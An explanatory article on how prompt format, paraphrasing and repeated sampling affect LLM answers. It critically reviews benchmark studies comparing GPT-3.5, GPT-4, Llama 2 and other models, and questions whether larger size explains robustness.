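# Why larger language models are more robust to prompt format and more consistent across responses

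## What prompt sensitivity and response consistency mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called a prompt, and continues it with a response. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's answers or scores change when someone alters the prompt in a way that should not matter. A model with low prompt sensitivity is called robust. Response consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to two versions of a question, or to one version sent twice. People often claim that larger models are more robust and more consistent, and they usually cite a Microsoft study, *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024), which found that format affected OpenAI's GPT-4 less than the earlier GPT-3.5.

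The two prompts below ask the same multiple-choice question, first in plain text and then in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data.

```
Which gas do green plants absorb for photosynthesis?
A) Oxygen
B) Carbon dioxide
C) Nitrogen
D) Helium
Answer:
```

```
{
  "question": "Which gas do green plants absorb for photosynthesis?",
  "options": {"A": "Oxygen", "B": "Carbon dioxide",
              "C": "Nitrogen", "D": "Helium"},
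  "answer": ""
}
```

The right answer to both is B, and most models will get a question this easy right both times. On harder questions, the layout alone can change which letter a model picks. The layout and punctuation around a question make up its prompt format, or template. Some experimenters make only small changes to the format. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as the punctuation after a label, capitalization, and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. Jia He and colleagues made larger changes, rewriting whole prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML while keeping the content the same.

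Prompts can also vary in wording. The 12 multiple-choice templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) vary both format and wording, since some number the options while others letter them, and each phrases its instruction differently. A full paraphrase is harder to control because the meaning may change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write paraphrases, discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and ran two automatic checks of meaning on the rest. People then read about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. A few of the changed answers in such a study may therefore be correct responses to a changed question. Typos, extra spacing and paraphrases are all called perturbations, which are changes that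 should not affect the right answer.

Finally, a tester can send the same prompt again. The answer may still differ, because the program that runs the model usually picks each word partly at random.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program samples one according to these probabilities. The model computes them using its parameters, which are numbers set during training. A model's size is its number of parameters, so "8B" in a model's name means it has eight billion.

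The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. If a model gives the letter B a probability of 60%, the program will print B about six times in ten at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0 it should print B every time, "at least theoretically" (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*), but identical prompts sometimes get different answers even then.

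A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good responses, which turns it into a chat model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar process, in which fine-tuning on human feedback follows training on prediction. Base models often need to see a task done before they can do it, so testers put a few solved examples, called few-shot examples, in the prompt before the real question. A prompt without any is zero-shot. Few-shot examples matter for format because each one repeats the layout. Sclar and colleagues kept the choice and order of examples fixed for each task, so that only the layout could account for a change in score.

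### Measures that compare scores

Most experiments use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and record accuracy, the share the model gets right. If a model scores 60%, 70%, 75% and 75% under four formats, its spread is the best score minus the worst, or 15 points. Sclar and colleagues introduced this measure for formats that are strictly equivalent, with the same fields and labels.

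Spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so it can grow but not shrink as a tester tries more formats. Sclar and colleagues sampled ten formats per task for their main comparison, so they call the result a lower bound. A spread over four formats is not directly comparable to a spread over several hundred, even though both are measured in accuracy points.

The standard deviation across prompts uses every score. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and is about 6 points for the four scores above. Hua and colleagues computed it over their 12 templates. The standard deviation can distinguish between cases that have the same spread. If eleven templates give 75% and one gives 60%, the spread is 15 points and the standard deviation is about 4. If six templates give 75% and six give 60%, the spread is still 15 points but the standard deviation is 7.5.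 A user who picks a template at random is much more likely to get the lower score in the second case.

He and colleagues used a relative measure, the coefficient of mean deviation, which is the average distance of the scores from their mean, divided by that mean. For the four scores above, it is 5 points divided by 70, or 0.07. A model that averaged 35% with the same average deviation would get 0.14. Dividing by the mean makes weak models look more sensitive. This may be reasonable if one cares about proportional losses, but it makes the measure depend partly on accuracy.

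### Measures that compare answers

He et al. define cross-prompt consistency as the share of questions that get the same answer under two equivalent prompts. If a model answers 100 questions in plain text and again in JSON, and 83 of the answers match, its consistency is 0.83. Matching wrong answers count as much as matching right ones. Other definitions require agreement across more prompts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies five templates to each input and defines output consistency as the share of inputs with identical predictions across all five. Adding a template can lower that share but not raise it.

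Measured sensitivity also depends on whether a tester compares answers or grades. A model that switches from C to D when the right option is B has changed its answer but not its grade. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares grades on questions where the right answers are known. It scores each question by the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. With 12 prompts there are 66 pairs, so a question the model gets right under nine prompts and wrong under three has 27 mixed pairs and scores 0.41. The average over all questions is the PromptSensiScore, and the paper regards a value below 0.1 as high robustness.

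Developers often don't have the correct answers to check a model's predictions against. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) defines a sensitivity measure for classification tasks that needs only the model's predictions across rephrasings. The paper uses "consistency" to mean how predictions vary among items in the same class, so its consistency figures are not comparable with those of He and colleagues.

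Faghih and colleagues measure sensitivity to paraphrasing by comparing a model's result on the original wording of each question with its majority result over all wordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two differ. Two flip rates measure how often an originally right answer becomes wrong under the majority, and how often a wrong one becomes right. Their reliability gap is the share of questions the model gets right under at least one wording minus the share it gets right under every wording. A model that is right on 80 of 100 questions under at least one wording, and on 50 under every wording, has a gap of 30 points.

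The brittleness score measures the share of variation in right and wrong answers that comes from changing the prompt rather than the question. If a model gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong under every prompt, all the variation is between questions and the score is zero.

Repeat consistency is the share of questions a model answers the same way when given the identical prompt again. Pinhanez and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted it as consistent if at least nine answers agreed. The measured consistency also depends on the number of repeats. If a model gives one option with probability 0.9 and a single other option the rest of the time, two answers will match 82% of the time, at least nine of ten will match 74% of the time, and all ten will match 35% of the time.

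This random variation can affect the other measures. If a tester compares two formats at a high temperature, some of the disagreement would have occurred even if one format had been sent twice. For this reason, He et al. set the temperature to zero in their consistency test on multiple-choice questions. Testers who sample at random can estimate how much variation the sampling alone produces and subtract it.

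### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two prompts can give the same accuracy while the model gets different questions right. Here is an invented case with ten questions.

| Format | Questions 1–3 | Questions 4–7 | Questions 8–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | right | right | wrong | 70% |
| JSON | wrong | right | right | 70% |

The spread is zero and so is the standard deviation, yet the answers agree on only four questions of ten.

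Real models come close to this. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority over the paraphrases, but the mismatch rate was 23%. The model gained as many right answers as it lost. Part of the 23% may also be movement between wrong answers and refusals, which were graded as a separate category. Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions under all 12 templates. The model's overall accuracy varied little, but the grade stayed the same across all templates for only 52% of the questions. This is a strict test, because a single answer graded differently is enough to fail it.

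A model's average accuracy can be stable while its answers to individual questions vary, even when the prompt stays the same. Pinhanez and colleagues ran the base model Llama-3-8B ten times on a general-knowledge benchmark at a temperature of 1. Its accuracy averaged 42.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but only 11% of the questions met the nine-in-ten standard.

If a model scores *a* under one prompt and *b* under another, it is right under both on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions. For example, at 80% and 75%, the model misses 20% of the questions under the first prompt and 25% under the second. Even if no question is missed under both, the misses cover only 45% of the questions, so the model must get the other 55% right under both prompts. In the invented case above, two scores of 70% require an overlap of at least 40%, which is the overlap in the table.

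When each question has one correct option, any two correct answers to it match, so consistency between two prompts is at least the sum of their accuracies minus 100%. That minimum is 90% if accuracy is 95% under both prompts, but zero if it is 50% under both. A difference in accuracy also limits consistency, because some answers must change. At 80% and 75% accuracy, consistency can be at most 95%. A more accurate model will therefore tend to look more consistent even if nothing else about it has improved, and comparisons between strong and weak models have to allow for this. The minimum falls as more prompts are compared. With 12 prompts at 95% accuracy each, the errors could in principle all fall on different questions and affect 60% of them, leaving only 40% answered correctly under every prompt.

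### Why scores near zero or one vary less

The mean score also limits the standard deviation. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and have mean *p*, their standard deviation cannot exceed √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The square of a number between 0 and 1 is no larger than the number itself, so the average of the squared scores is at most *p*. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, equals that average minus *p*², so it is at most *p* − *p*². The limit on the standard deviation is 0.40 at *p* = 0.2, 0.50 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.22 at *p* = 0.95.

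For a single question graded right or wrong, the standard deviation always equals this limit. If the model is right under a share *p* of the prompts, the standard deviation of its grades is exactly √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For whole benchmarks, the standard deviation can be far below the limit. At 95% accuracy the limit is about 22 points, so closeness to 100% does not by itself explain a standard deviation of 2 points. Still, small variation near either end of the scale is not evidence of robustness without further support.

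*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) measures how models respond when irrelevant text is put in front of questions. Instability is the average size of the change, up or down, in a model's chance of answering each question correctly. A second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop in that chance over the worst-hit tenth of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but it had answered just 3.8% of them correctly before the text was added. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a low instability figure can partly reflect a floor effect.

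### Size and capability

In this literature, "larger" often means "newer, better trained and more capable". The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, for example, withholds the model's size, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume GPT-4 has more parameters than GPT-3.5. They add that it probably had more training data and is clearly the more capable model overall. Any of these differences might explain steadier answers. Secrecy about size has since become common. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size.

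Published sizes are also not enough to compare models of different ages, because newer models do more with fewer parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) divides the size that a reference model would need for the same benchmark results by a model's actual size, and finds that this ratio doubles about every three months. If the trend held exactly for a year, a model of about 4 billion parameters would match one of 70 billion from the year before. On tests of factual recall, however, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds no detectable gain over time among 100 open models once size is held fixed. A small recent model may therefore reason as well as an old large one but know fewer facts, so the result of a robustness test can depend on whether its questions require reasoning or factual recall.

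Training can also change consistency without changing model size. In the repetition test by Pinhanez and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B answered 50% of questions consistently at a temperature of 1, compared with 11% for the base version.

Only comparisons within one model family come close to isolating the effect of size. Sclar and colleagues compared Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion. Models in a family share a developer and much of their design, which rules out many other explanations. Accuracy remains a possible explanation, because larger models are usually also more accurate, and higher accuracy by itself raises consistency.

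## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tested on four prompt formats

In a study published in November 2024, He et al. tested four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from 2023 on the same prompts written in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. Markdown marks headings and lists with symbols such as # and *. YAML and JSON both store content in named fields, but YAML separates the fields by indentation.

The two GPT-3.5 models were GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and GPT-3.5-turbo-16k-0613, which accepts longer prompts. The other two were GPT-4-32k-0613 and GPT-4-1106-preview, the first release of GPT-4 Turbo. The four digits in each name give the version date, so 0613 means June 13 and 1106 means November 6.

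The study used six benchmarks. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval has 164 short Python programming problems. In NER Finance, a model must find named entities, such as companies, in financial documents. In FIND, it must work out a hidden function from example inputs and outputs. CodeXGLUE and HumanEval-X test translation from one programming language to another.

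On each benchmark, He and colleagues first used a paired t-test to compare a model's best format with its worst. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but the test is too lenient because they picked the two formats after seeing the scores. If four formats were equally good, the best would still beat the worst at the one-sided 5% level about 35% of the time. This hardly matters on MMLU, where even a two-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but it matters more on HumanEval, where a single problem is worth 0.6 points.

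Their other two measures were cross-prompt consistency and the coefficient of mean deviation.

### Scores on MMLU

The table gives the MMLU scores of three of the models, in percent, with the average deviation in points.

| Model | Plain text | Markdown | YAML | JSON | Average deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 2.9 | 0.053 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 81.0 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 2.7 | 0.034 |
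| GPT-4-32k-0613 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 77.8 | 1.2 | 0.015 |

GPT-3.5's scores on the four formats have a mean of 55.1. Before rounding, they differ from it by 0.7, 5.1, 1.2 and 4.6 points. The average difference is 2.9 points, or 0.053 of the mean. For GPT-4-1106-preview, the average difference is 2.7 points from a mean of 79.2, or 0.034 of the mean.

By this measure, both GPT-4 models are more robust than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4-1106-preview's scores vary by almost as many points as GPT-3.5's, and its coefficient is lower mainly because its mean is higher. The relative change in error rate is an equally reasonable measure, and by that measure GPT-4-1106-preview is more sensitive to format than GPT-3.5. Moving from its best format to its worst raises GPT-4-1106-preview's error rate by 39%, from 18.7% to 26.1%, while GPT-3.5's rises by 24%, from 40.3% to 50.0%. GPT-4-32k varies least on all three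 measures.

The individual scores are better evidence of GPT-4's robustness. Without JSON, the spread is 0.5 points for GPT-4-1106-preview and 0.7 for GPT-4-32k, while GPT-3.5's spread stays above 5 points no matter which format is left out. So the GPT-4 models scored nearly the same on three of the formats and worse on JSON, while GPT-3.5 was sensitive to all four.

The best format also differed between models. JSON gave GPT-3.5 its highest score and both GPT-4 models their lowest, and Markdown did the reverse. A developer who had tuned a prompt's format for GPT-3.5 would therefore have picked the worst of the four formats for GPT-4.

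### GPT-4's failure with JSON on HumanEval

The largest format effect for which He and colleagues give scores was in a GPT-4 model. GPT-4-32k solved 125 of the 164 HumanEval problems (76.2%) with its best format and 36 (21.95%) with JSON. The JSON score is less than half the 48.1% that OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives for GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark.

When the prompt was in JSON, the model often reasoned about the problem and then stopped without writing any code. Its programming ability was presumably unchanged, since the problems were the same. But the failure was more than a grading error, because a user who sent that prompt would have received no program.

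The "laziness" that OpenAI acknowledged in early 2024 is a doubtful explanation for the failure, though He and colleagues connect the two. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced a GPT-4 Turbo preview meant to complete tasks more thoroughly than "the previous preview model". That description fits GPT-4-1106-preview, which did not collapse on HumanEval. GPT-4-32k-0613, which did collapse, is an older version that the announcement does not discuss.

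GPT-4-32k's coefficient of mean deviation on HumanEval is about 0.32. He and colleagues nevertheless write that this model's coefficient never exceeds 0.043, and that GPT-3.5's ranges from 0.035 to 0.176. The 0.043 maximum cannot include the HumanEval result. For any four scores, the coefficient is at least the difference between the best and worst scores divided by twice their sum. Here the difference is 54.25 and the sum is 98.15, so the coefficient must be at least about 0.28 whatever the other two scores were, well above the highest figure they give for GPT-3.5.

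A single collapse should not count for much in judging how a typical change of format affects a typical task, and GPT-4-32k was the steadiest model on MMLU. But the collapse, which an average over tasks would hide, is the most important result in the study for deciding whether one can safely change the format without testing it again.

### The 40% figure for code translation

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on a code translation task varied by up to 40% depending on the prompt template. Readers often cite this figure without saying what it is a percentage of.

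The abstract's 40% figure does not match the scores for translating C# into Java, where GPT-3.5 varied by about 9 points between its best and worst formats and one of the GPT-4 models varied by 15. A 9-point difference would be a 40% increase only if the lower score were about 22. The abstract does not name the programming languages or give the two scores behind the figure.

Elsewhere the paper uses percentages for relative changes. It reports a boost of over 300% in GPT-4-32k's HumanEval score when the prompt format changes from JSON to plain text, but the higher score is about 3.5 times the lower one, an increase of about 250%. The 40% may also be a relative change, and if so, it can't be compared with a spread in percentage points.

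The C#-to-Java result is a second exception to the claim about GPT-4, and unlike the HumanEval failure, it does not involve a near-total collapse. By the same minimum as before, a 15-point spread implies a coefficient of at least 0.04 even if the best score was 100. If the best and worst scores were a more ordinary 80 and 65, the coefficient would be at least 0.05, about the same as GPT-3.5's on MMLU.

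### Agreement between formats

He et al. also measured consistency, or how often a model gave the same answer in two formats. On MMLU, the GPT-4 models' consistency was above 0.5, while GPT-3.5's was below 0.5 for every pair of formats. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer in Markdown and JSON only 16% of the time.

These figures measure agreement across formats at a temperature of zero. They do not measure how often GPT-4 repeats its answer to an identical prompt, although people sometimes cite the study for that. Some of the disagreement may also have been unrelated to format. When OpenAI added a setting for reproducible outputs in November 2023, it promised consistent responses only "most of the time".

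GPT-4's consistency above 0.5 follows almost entirely from its accuracy. GPT-4-1106-preview scored 81% in Markdown and 74% in JSON, so at least 55% of its answers must be correct in both formats and therefore agree. For GPT-4-32k the minimum is 59%.

GPT-3.5's 16% agreement between Markdown and JSON is hard to explain, given that it scored 50% in Markdown and 60% in JSON. If getting a question right in one format were unrelated to getting it right in the other, both answers would be right on about 30% of the questions. Shared wrong answers would add around 7 points if the model picked wrong options evenly. Real agreement should be higher still, because easy questions tend to be easy in both formats. To get 16%, GPT-3.5 would have to be more likely to answer a question correctly in JSON if it had got it wrong in Markdown.

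That is possible, since 16% is above the minimum of 10%, but a more likely explanation is that the comparison used the raw text of the responses. A model that replies "B" to a Markdown prompt might reply to a JSON prompt with a JSON object containing "B". A grader that extracts the letter would mark both as correct, but a raw text comparison would count them as different. This is an inference from the numbers, and He and colleagues do not describe such an error. If it is right, the 16% reflects how much GPT-3.5 changed the form of its replies, and we don't know how often it changed its choice.

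He and colleagues took the measure from *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which applied it differently. Shu, Zhang and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with 693 statements from psychological questionnaires, and compared which valid option, such as yes or no, the model favored before and after a change to the prompt. Differences in the wording of answers therefore don't affect the result, and neither does accuracy, because the statements have no right answers.

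The layout changes were small, such as replacing a line break with a space, or "Answer:" with "Response:". Across eight such changes, GPT-3.5 kept between 84% and 97% of its answers, with an average of 92%, and GPT-4 kept between 88% and 95%, with an average of 93%. This measure ignores whether the answers were correct, and on it the two models were almost equally consistent.

This does not refute He and colleagues, since rewriting a whole prompt in JSON is a much larger change than moving a line break. Agreement is also easier when there are only two possible answers. A model that picked at random would agree with itself half the time, and one that always said yes would agree every time. Still, a model that keeps 92% of its answers under small changes would have to be extremely sensitive to large ones to keep only 16%, which is another reason to doubt that figure.

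GPT-3.5's accuracy is also lower than expected. It scored 50% to 60% on MMLU in this study, while the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives it 70.0% with five solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 74% to 81% in this study and 86.4% in the report. Different prompts and model versions could explain both gaps, but the grader may also have missed some correct answers. If it missed more in some formats than in others, part of GPT-3.5's measured sensitivity to format would come from scoring errors.

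### Size, training and release date

Even if every score is accurate, the study cannot separate the effect of GPT-4's undisclosed size from that of its data and training. Tuning is an especially plausible alternative to size. When OpenAI released GPT-4-1106-preview, it said the model was better than its predecessors at following instructions carefully, including instructions to write in a particular format. On the same day it released a new GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had improved by 38% in the company's own tests of writing formats such as JSON, XML and YAML. OpenAI did not say the new model was larger, and its price per input token was a third lower than the standard version's. He and colleagues tested the earlier June version of GPT-3.5, so the GPT-4 model they compared it with also benefited from about five months of further work on following formats.

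The improvement concerned output formats, while He and colleagues varied the prompt format. The two are probably related, because a model given a JSON prompt has to either answer in JSON or switch to another format.

GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and GPT-4-32k-0613 are a fairer comparison because they have the same version date. The GPT-4 model was far steadier across formats on MMLU, with a coefficient of 0.015 against 0.053 for the GPT-3.5 model, but its HumanEval score collapsed when the prompt was in JSON. These two results are the strongest evidence for and against GPT-4's robustness, respectively.

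Comparing the two GPT-4 models also doesn't show whether larger models are more robust to prompt format. GPT-4 Turbo cost a sixth as much as GPT-4-32k per input token and a quarter as much per output token. The lower price may partly reflect a smaller model, but price also depends on hardware, efficiency and business strategy. Size alone cannot explain why the models' order reversed between benchmarks. If Turbo was the smaller model, the larger one was less sensitive to format on MMLU but much more sensitive on HumanEval.

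The *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that the base version of GPT-4 did as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions as the version tuned on human feedback. This shows that GPT-4's knowledge came mostly from its initial training. It doesn't rule out tuning as an explanation for GPT-4's robustness, because two models can have the same average under one set of prompts and react very differently when the prompts change.

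### A test in which GPT-3.5 was steadier

A month after He and colleagues' study appeared, a smaller experiment found GPT-3.5 more robust than GPT-4. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) tested whether paraphrasing a question changes a model's written answers more than they vary when the wording stays the same.

Their method has four steps:

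1. Sample several answers to the original question and several to the paraphrase.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar each pair of answers is.
3. Compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and paraphrase answers. The difference between these two distributions is the effect size.
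4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the change is statistically significant.

This approach accounts for random sampling, which a comparison of single answers cannot do. The table gives the share of paraphrases that produced a significant change, as a mean and standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds.

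| Model | Share of significant changes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| SmolLM-135M | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| MagicPrompt | 0.45 | 0.23 |

GPT-3.5's answers showed statistically significant changes a third as often as GPT-4's. Its rate of 0.05 is about what the test would produce if paraphrasing had no effect on GPT-3.5, since a 5% significance threshold gives a false positive about one time in twenty.

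However, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's standard deviation is twice its average. Four runs with no significant changes and one with 75% would give exactly these figures. The effect sizes were also almost the same, at 0.22 for GPT-3.5 and 0.23 for GPT-4. The experiment therefore does not show that either model was more robust.

The two GPT models were more robust than most of the others in the table, and Rauba and colleagues describe a clear trend in which more advanced models are more robust. But Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, did better than GPT-4, and GPT-2, released in 2019, did better than three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. The standard deviations are so large that the order of the models in the middle of the table means little.

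This experiment used the November version of GPT-3.5, which has improved instruction following, and the June version of GPT-4. He and colleagues used the June version of GPT-3.5, and one of their GPT-4 models was from November. If recent tuning matters more than size, GPT-3.5 should do relatively better in this later experiment, and it did. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies measured different things.

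Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) omit the paraphrase table from the later version of the work, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. There they put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four others, including a comedian and a child, to change them.

Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 changed significantly under any medical role, which the paper cites as evidence that larger models are more robust. But three of the seven smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt, had no significant changes either. The seven smaller models had 7 significant results in 28 tests, compared with none in 8 for the two GPT models. If 7 significant results were distributed at random among the 36 tests, all of them would fall on the smaller models about 14% of the time.

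A medical role may also be a relevant change, since a nurse and a doctor might reasonably give different advice. A model can also pass this half of the test by ignoring its instructions. MagicPrompt did not change significantly under the comedian or child roles either, whereas Llama-3.1-8B responded to three of the four non-medical roles, one more than GPT-4.

Whether GPT-3.5 counts as robust here also depends on how finely the embedding model distinguishes one answer from another. In an appendix, Rauba and colleagues repeat the role experiment with four embedding models. With the first, the figures are identical to those for GPT-3.5 in the main experiment, and no medical role produces a significant change. With each of the other three, all four medical roles do, although their effects are much smaller than those of the comedian and child roles.

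## Llama 2 at three sizes, where size brought little gain

Llama 2 allows a cleaner test of size than the GPT models do, because Meta released it in 2023 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and let researchers download all three. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, even the 70B version was very sensitive to prompt format and wording. Llama 2 is now old and weak, but papers still cite these results as evidence that larger models are not more robust.

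### How FormatSpread works

Sclar and colleagues wanted to vary only details that could not affect a prompt's meaning, so they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted format. Each format consists of fields, and each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The rules allow changes to the separators, the capitalization of labels, the characters between fields and the numbering of options. They forbid changes to the words of the labels or the order of the fields. These two formats are therefore equivalent:

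```
Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}
```

```
PASSAGE - {text}
ANSWER - {text}
```

If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. The rules also exclude unnatural layouts, such as a line break after each label but none between the fields.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers per task. One shortcut would be to start from a single format and make small changes, keeping those that improve the score. To test this, Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did about a third of the time, as it would if the scores were random.

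Their tool, FormatSpread, instead uses Thompson sampling. This method suits problems like that of a gambler who must find the best of many slot machines without wasting too many plays on the others. It has four steps:

1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy. At first, every distribution is centered on the accuracy of the task's original format.
2. Draw a random number from each distribution and pick the format with the highest draw.
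3. Test that format on a small batch of new questions and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone. Then look for the worst format in the same way, picking the lowest draw each time and keeping the results of the first search.

The method uses beta distributions, which are simple to update. If the original format gets 50% of questions right, each distribution starts as Beta(5, 5), whose mean is 5/(5 + 5). Suppose a format then gets 14 of 20 questions right. Adding the 14 right answers to the first number and the 6 wrong answers to the second gives Beta(19, 11), whose mean is 63%. That format is now more likely to have the highest draw, so it gets more tests. With 51,200 answers per task, this search came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the answers evenly among the formats left an error of 4 points.

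### Large spreads at every size

For their main comparison, Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, with one or five solved examples in the prompt. They tested the base versions of Llama 2 and two versions of Falcon 7B, another open model. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points. Chance could account for some of this. If ten formats each had a true accuracy of 50% and their results were independent, the best would still beat the worst by about 5 points on average over 1,000 questions. Chance probably contributed less than that here, because every format was tested on the same questions.

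Chance cannot explain the larger effects. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. The largest spread was 76 points, for the 13B model.

Which size scored higher could depend on the prompt format, so a benchmark that uses a single format can rank the 70B model below the 13B model. When one of these two models won by at least 2 points under one format, the other won by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

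Tuning the format on a small model would not have helped much with a larger one. When one format beat another on Llama 2 7B, it also beat it on the 13B model 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Sclar and colleagues then ran the full search over 320 formats on Llama 2 70B, with one solved example in the prompt. They stored the model's parameters at reduced precision to save memory, which may have changed some answers. The median spread was 17.1 points, and a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29.2. These figures can't be compared with the smaller models' spreads, which were measured over ten formats.

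The largest spread was 88 points, on a task with two answer choices. The 70B model scored 92% with the best format and 4% with the worst. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the worst format made the model favor the wrong option almost every time.

On two sets of five-option problems, the best and worst formats differed by at most one percentage point. But the 70B model got only 21% to 24% right, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, so these small spreads are not signs of robustness either.

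In the same search, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points, far below Llama 2 70B's 17.1, but the two models were graded differently. For Llama 2, Sclar and colleagues checked which listed option the model gave the highest probability (log-likelihood scoring). They did not have those probabilities for GPT-3.5, so they graded the text it wrote. Grading written text gave larger spreads on the open models, with medians of 12 to 28 points over ten formats, so the change of method probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's smaller spread. Its training as a chat model might, although instruction tuning did not remove Falcon 7B's sensitivity to format.

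The grading method can also reverse the effect of a format change. On a task that involved sorting passages into four kinds of stereotype, removing the colon after each label raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under log-likelihood scoring. When Sclar and colleagues graded written answers instead, removing the colon lowered accuracy from 61% to 33%.

Sclar and colleagues claim only that sensitivity remains as models grow, so the 70B model may still have been somewhat less sensitive than the 7B.

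### Eleven phrasings of each request

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request and people corrected them, giving eleven phrasings including the original.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answer with its own answer to the request and estimated the probability that the model's answer was better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, and 50% means the model is as good as GPT-4 Turbo. For each request, Cao and colleagues calculated the mean, lowest, highest and standard deviation of the win rates over the eleven phrasings, then averaged each of these over all requests. The table gives the results for the chat versions of Llama 2 and of Gemma, a family of open models from Google.

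| Model | Mean win rate (%) | Worst phrasing (%) | Best phrasing (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 19.1 |

Larger models had higher average win rates, but their standard deviations were also higher than those of the smallest model in each family. Cao and colleagues concluded that larger models follow instructions better without being more robust.

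The paper's most quoted result is the 45-point gap between the best and worst phrasings for Llama 2 70B. The best and worst phrasings are different for each request, so no single style of prompt produced the 9.4% win rate on the worst phrasings, although *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes that figure as the score of the model's "worst prompt". The gap also grows with the number of phrasings, from an average of 16 points with two per request to 34 with five.

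Some of the gap may come from random sampling rather than wording. Unlike Rauba and colleagues' method, the standard deviations in the table do not separate the two.

The weak agreement between models is consistent with this concern. Cao and colleagues tested whether models did well on the same phrasings using Kendall's W, which measures the agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The three Llama 2 models averaged 0.44, which the paper classes as moderate agreement. But three unrelated rankings have an expected W of 1/3. For *k* rankings, the average correlation between pairs is (*kW* − 1)/(*k* − 1), so a W of 0.44 for three models means an average correlation of about 0.16.

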